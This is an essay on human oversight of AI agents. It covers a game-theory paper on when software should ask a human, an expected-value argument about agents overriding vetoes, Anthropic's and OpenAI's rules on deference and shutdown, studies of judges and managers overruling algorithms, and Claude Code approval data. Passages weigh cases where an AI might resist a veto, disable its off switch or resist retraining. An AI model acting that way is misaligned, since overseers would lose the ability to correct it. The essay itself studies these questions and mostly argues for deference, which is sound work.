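Alice can't test everything, so somebody has to choose which proposals she checks. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) leave that choice to both sides. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and an added layer of software chooses whether to carry it out or ask a human. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the system or oversee it. She can change or stop the action only if the software asks and she has chosen to oversee. She can't intervene if the software acts without asking, so the model covers cases where forcing a stop is impossible or impractical.

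Their main theorem gives two conditions under which, if switching from asking to acting outright is at least as good for the software, it is also at least as good for her. One is that a single shared quantity tracks what either side gains by changing its own behaviour. The other is that being asked less often doesn't, in itself, make her worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the software and the human the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing (50, 0.1 and 0.1 in their first experiment). If the next action has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and oversight would prevent the harm, the expected rewards for that step are as follows:

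| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts outright | −5 | −5.1 |
| Software asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the software to ask and the human to oversee. But the software gains nothing by asking if the human is trusting it, and the human gains nothing by overseeing if the software never asks. Both can therefore settle into the top left-hand cell, where the software doesn't ask, the human doesn't oversee, and neither can do better by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever a safe arrangement exists, there is a safe one with as little oversight as possible that neither side can improve on without risking safety, but this doesn't guarantee that two learners will find it.

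In their experiments, the learners found it. The first experiment used a small grid with lava that the original system had never learned to avoid. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not where the goal was, so she replaced dangerous ones with random safe moves. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent of cases to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent.

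The second experiment trained two copies of a language model on 114 vaguely worded office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and tested them on 30 more. One copy played the software and the other the human.

| | Software asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These results show that two systems can learn to save their checks for when they're needed, but not that a person would catch the mistakes. No people took part, and joint oversight always prevented the harm in these tasks. The designers had also marked which steps were risky and set the penalties.

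The guarantee weakens quickly if the human and the agent have different goals. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can lower the human's total value by up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99 and κ at only 0.1, the limit is 40, nearly as large as the loss from an unsafe action in the first experiment. So a principal who lets an agent decide when to ask has to be quite sure of the agent's goals.

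### When nobody can verify the agent's values

Suppose an AI agent is confident that it should go ahead with an action its principal has vetoed. It may have good reasons, but an agent with bad values or a faulty model would be just as confident. If the principal can't tell these agents apart, she has to choose one rule for all of them.

Say that 95 per cent of such confident agents are right. Overriding her gains g when the agent is right and loses c when it is wrong. Letting agents override her is worthwhile only if

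0.95g > 0.05c,

which means that c must be less than 19 times g. If a good override saves a booking worth $100, a bad one must lose less than $1,900. That may well be true of hotels. It is less likely for an AI system that can disable its own off switch, because a bad override could then prevent every later correction.

If the principal could confirm that 99 per cent of confident agents were right, the limit would rise to 99 times g. Better ways of checking an agent's values would therefore justify giving it more freedom, even if the agent stayed the same. The calculation treats each override as an independent gamble, but copies of one AI model are likely to share the same faults, so a principal with a thousand copies may find that nearly all of them are wrong at once.

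Anthropic uses a version of this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight while people have no good way to verify an AI system's values and judgement. Claude may sometimes be right that resisting would do good, and may even know it. But Anthropic argues that people don't have Claude's evidence, and it wants Claude to be an AI they can reasonably trust based on the evidence they do have.

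Anthropic also wants Claude to keep this commitment even when it is confident in its own judgement. That would avoid the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI stops accepting correction once it has learned enough. Even if Rob became certain of Alice's tastes, he would still have a reason to accept her veto, because she would be no better able to check what he had learned. This reason matters only to an agent that already cares whether people can trust it, and developers can't yet verify that their training has produced such an agent.

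OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, relies less on argument and more on who has authority. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Its 2025 versions tell models not to pursue goals of their own beyond that chain, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. They also tell models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

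### Bad orders

One objection is that if a good agent never resists its principal, a principal who wants to do harm gets a very capable assistant.

An agent can accept every veto and still refuse to carry out a harmful instruction, because refusing, like a veto, means the action isn't taken. The objection therefore applies to the power to give orders, not to a veto. Anthropic relies on this distinction. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, openly objecting to something it finds sufficiently unethical and declining to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to prevent it. If someone steals the model, or Anthropic commits extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not resist being shut down or retrained. OpenAI's rules likewise prohibit some kinds of help, whatever a developer or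 user asks for.

This answer covers most bad orders, but not the cases where stopping causes the harm. A principal could order a shutdown halfway through an emergency repair, or veto a sea wall that would have protected her neighbours from flooding. She could also retrain a good agent into a worse one that no longer refuses. An agent that resisted only in these cases would be better than one that never resists, if anyone could tell it apart from an agent that wrongly believed it was in such a case.

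Anthropic acknowledges that never resisting a veto will sometimes lead to worse outcomes, and that the losses may not be small. It accepts those losses because it thinks building AI systems that resist at all is too dangerous while people understand so little about the systems' motives, and it says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. The 19-to-1 calculation supports that position only while bad overrides could do far more harm than good overrides prevent. It also depends on the people holding the veto not being the greater danger, which checking the agent cannot establish.

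## How well people use the vetoes they hold

The value of a veto depends on how often its holder is right to refuse, and the models so far have used assumed values for this rate. Even a low error rate matters, since a confident Rob stops asking Alice once she errs more than 1.2 per cent of the time. Researchers have measured how people overrule recommendations in courts and hiring offices, and Anthropic has published data on how programmers supervise its coding agent.

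### Three ways to misuse a veto

In the off-switch game, the agent's gain from deferring instead of acting outright is

−Pr(veto) × E[U given veto].

Alice can reduce this gain by refusing good actions, which raises E[U given veto] and can make the gain negative.

She can also approve bad actions, which makes Pr(veto) lower than it should be. This mistake shrinks the gain towards zero but can't make it negative on its own.

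She can also answer without looking. If she approves everything, Pr(veto) is 0 and her veto makes no difference. If she refuses now and then, E[U given veto] equals E[U], as it did when she picked her refusals by lottery.

### The outcome nobody sees

Mistaken refusals are the hardest of these failures to measure, because nobody sees how a blocked action would have turned out. People can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, a rejected applicant would have quit after a month, or a blocked command would have deleted a database.

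A court's records show how many released defendants got into trouble, but not how many detained defendants would have if released. The court can't assume that the two groups are alike, because judges chose whom to detain.

### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, software scored the defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. Detaining someone the software would release is the closest equivalent to a veto.

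A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, to separate skill from strictness. At a fixed rate, a judge who detains one more harmless person must also release one more person who will commit misconduct, so the comparison counts mistaken refusals and approvals together.

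Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released just over 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100 per cent. From this they estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. They repeated the process for defendants below each risk score to estimate the software's results at different release rates.

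The estimated share of judges who do worse than the software depends mostly on this step. When Angelova and colleagues instead used only the best and worst possible assumptions about detained defendants, that share could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

With the extrapolation, an estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14 points).

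These are shares of judges, not of refusals. The paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of how often a refusal was right. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If the rate for everyone would have been 14.7 per cent, the rate for the detained 17 per cent would have been

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9 per cent.

So only about one detention in eleven prevented any misconduct, a lower share than if the judges had detained people at random. This estimate is fragile, because a one-point error in the 14.7 figure would move it by about six points.

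Although the judges may have been pursuing something other than a low rate of misconduct, the law barred them from doing so, and the results barely change when Angelova and colleagues weight each offence by its harm to society. They also found that judges who were more accurate than the software tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

### What the better judges seem to know

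The other 10 per cent of judges improved on the software. This doesn't look like luck, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar scores and records. To see how the two groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the software used. The two models performed about equally well, but the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others underperformed theirs. The difference therefore seems to come from information that the software didn't use.

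In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the others gave more weight to race. The weaker judges were also harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct especially well. After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been accused of a serious violent crime, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges showed no clear reaction.

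In the off-switch game, a human's private information is a reason to let her refuse. Here, most judges had such information but made worse decisions when they used it. An employer or court choosing who should hold a veto would want the exceptions, but experience, politics and legal training didn't identify them. The only background that clearly mattered was police work, and judges who had done it were less likely to be among the exceptions.

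More pressure on judges doesn't seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation can also affect a decision without adding any information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. A judge's approval then partly reflects the recommendation itself, so it is weaker evidence that the recommendation was good.

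### Managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, and could still hire whomever they liked (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). The study counted it as an "exception" when a manager passed over an applicant in a higher group to hire someone from a lower one. Workers stayed about 15 per cent longer once the firms used the test.

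Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compare managers who faced similar applicants. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with workers who stayed longer. Instead, their workers left sooner on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

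This method needs fewer assumptions about the people who were turned away, but it shows only that managers who make more exceptions tend to make worse hires. It doesn't show which exceptions were mistakes, or whether a few managers were good at making them. Unlike the bail study, it has no random assignment, so other differences between managers' workplaces could explain part of the result. A manager who makes an exception also picks a replacement, so a bad result could come from that choice as well as from the refusal.

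In the hiring study, people who overruled more did worse, but in the bail study, how often people overruled had no clear link to how well they did, so a principal can't judge an overseer just by counting refusals.

Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for a heart condition did no better than chance. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they knew more.

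### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, which gives them a veto much like the one in the off-switch game. All the figures on how they use this veto are Anthropic's own data about its product, and it published some of them to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

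Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

People may be reviewing commands carefully even when they approve almost all of them. If 3 per cent of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Refusals don't show whether people are reviewing carefully either, because nobody sees what a refused command would have done.

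Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a command it already knew was dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which suggests that many had stopped checking.

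A made-up example shows how much that decline could matter. Suppose one command in 1,000 does damage worth 500, the rest are harmless and worth 1 each, and the user also refuses 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Dangerous commands the user catches | Expected damage prevented per 1,000 commands | Value lost through mistaken refusals | Gain from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 85 | 30 | 55 |
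| 13.6% | 68 | 30 | 38 |
| 5% | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The user refuses about 30 commands in every row. In the bottom row, E[U given veto] rises just above zero, so the agent would do better not to ask. In practice, a mistaken refusal may lose less than the table implies, because the agent can often find another way to do the job. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment measures only mistaken approvals.

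The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Real users seem to examine some proposals more closely. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are probably easier to judge, though a user who rejects one may only want it revised.

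Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but points out that the check still let 11 per cent through. In an earlier test on only 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 per cent. It blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

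### How supervision changes with experience

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, while new users did so in about 5 per cent.

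Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: new users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones watch and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for levels of autonomy, they move from approver to observer. That interpretation is reasonable, but an interruption isn't always a veto. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who give up on the product early never reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who stays.

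The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm. Watching works best for actions that people can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions on the service through which other companies use Claude were irreversible. But people had some involvement in only 67 per cent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see what checks its customers carried out elsewhere.

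### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

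These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from their original general date of 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

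Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The testers who approved dangerous commands fit that description. The article has no equally specific requirement about the opposite error, overruling a system that should have been left alone, which most of the bail judges and many of the hiring managers appear to have made.
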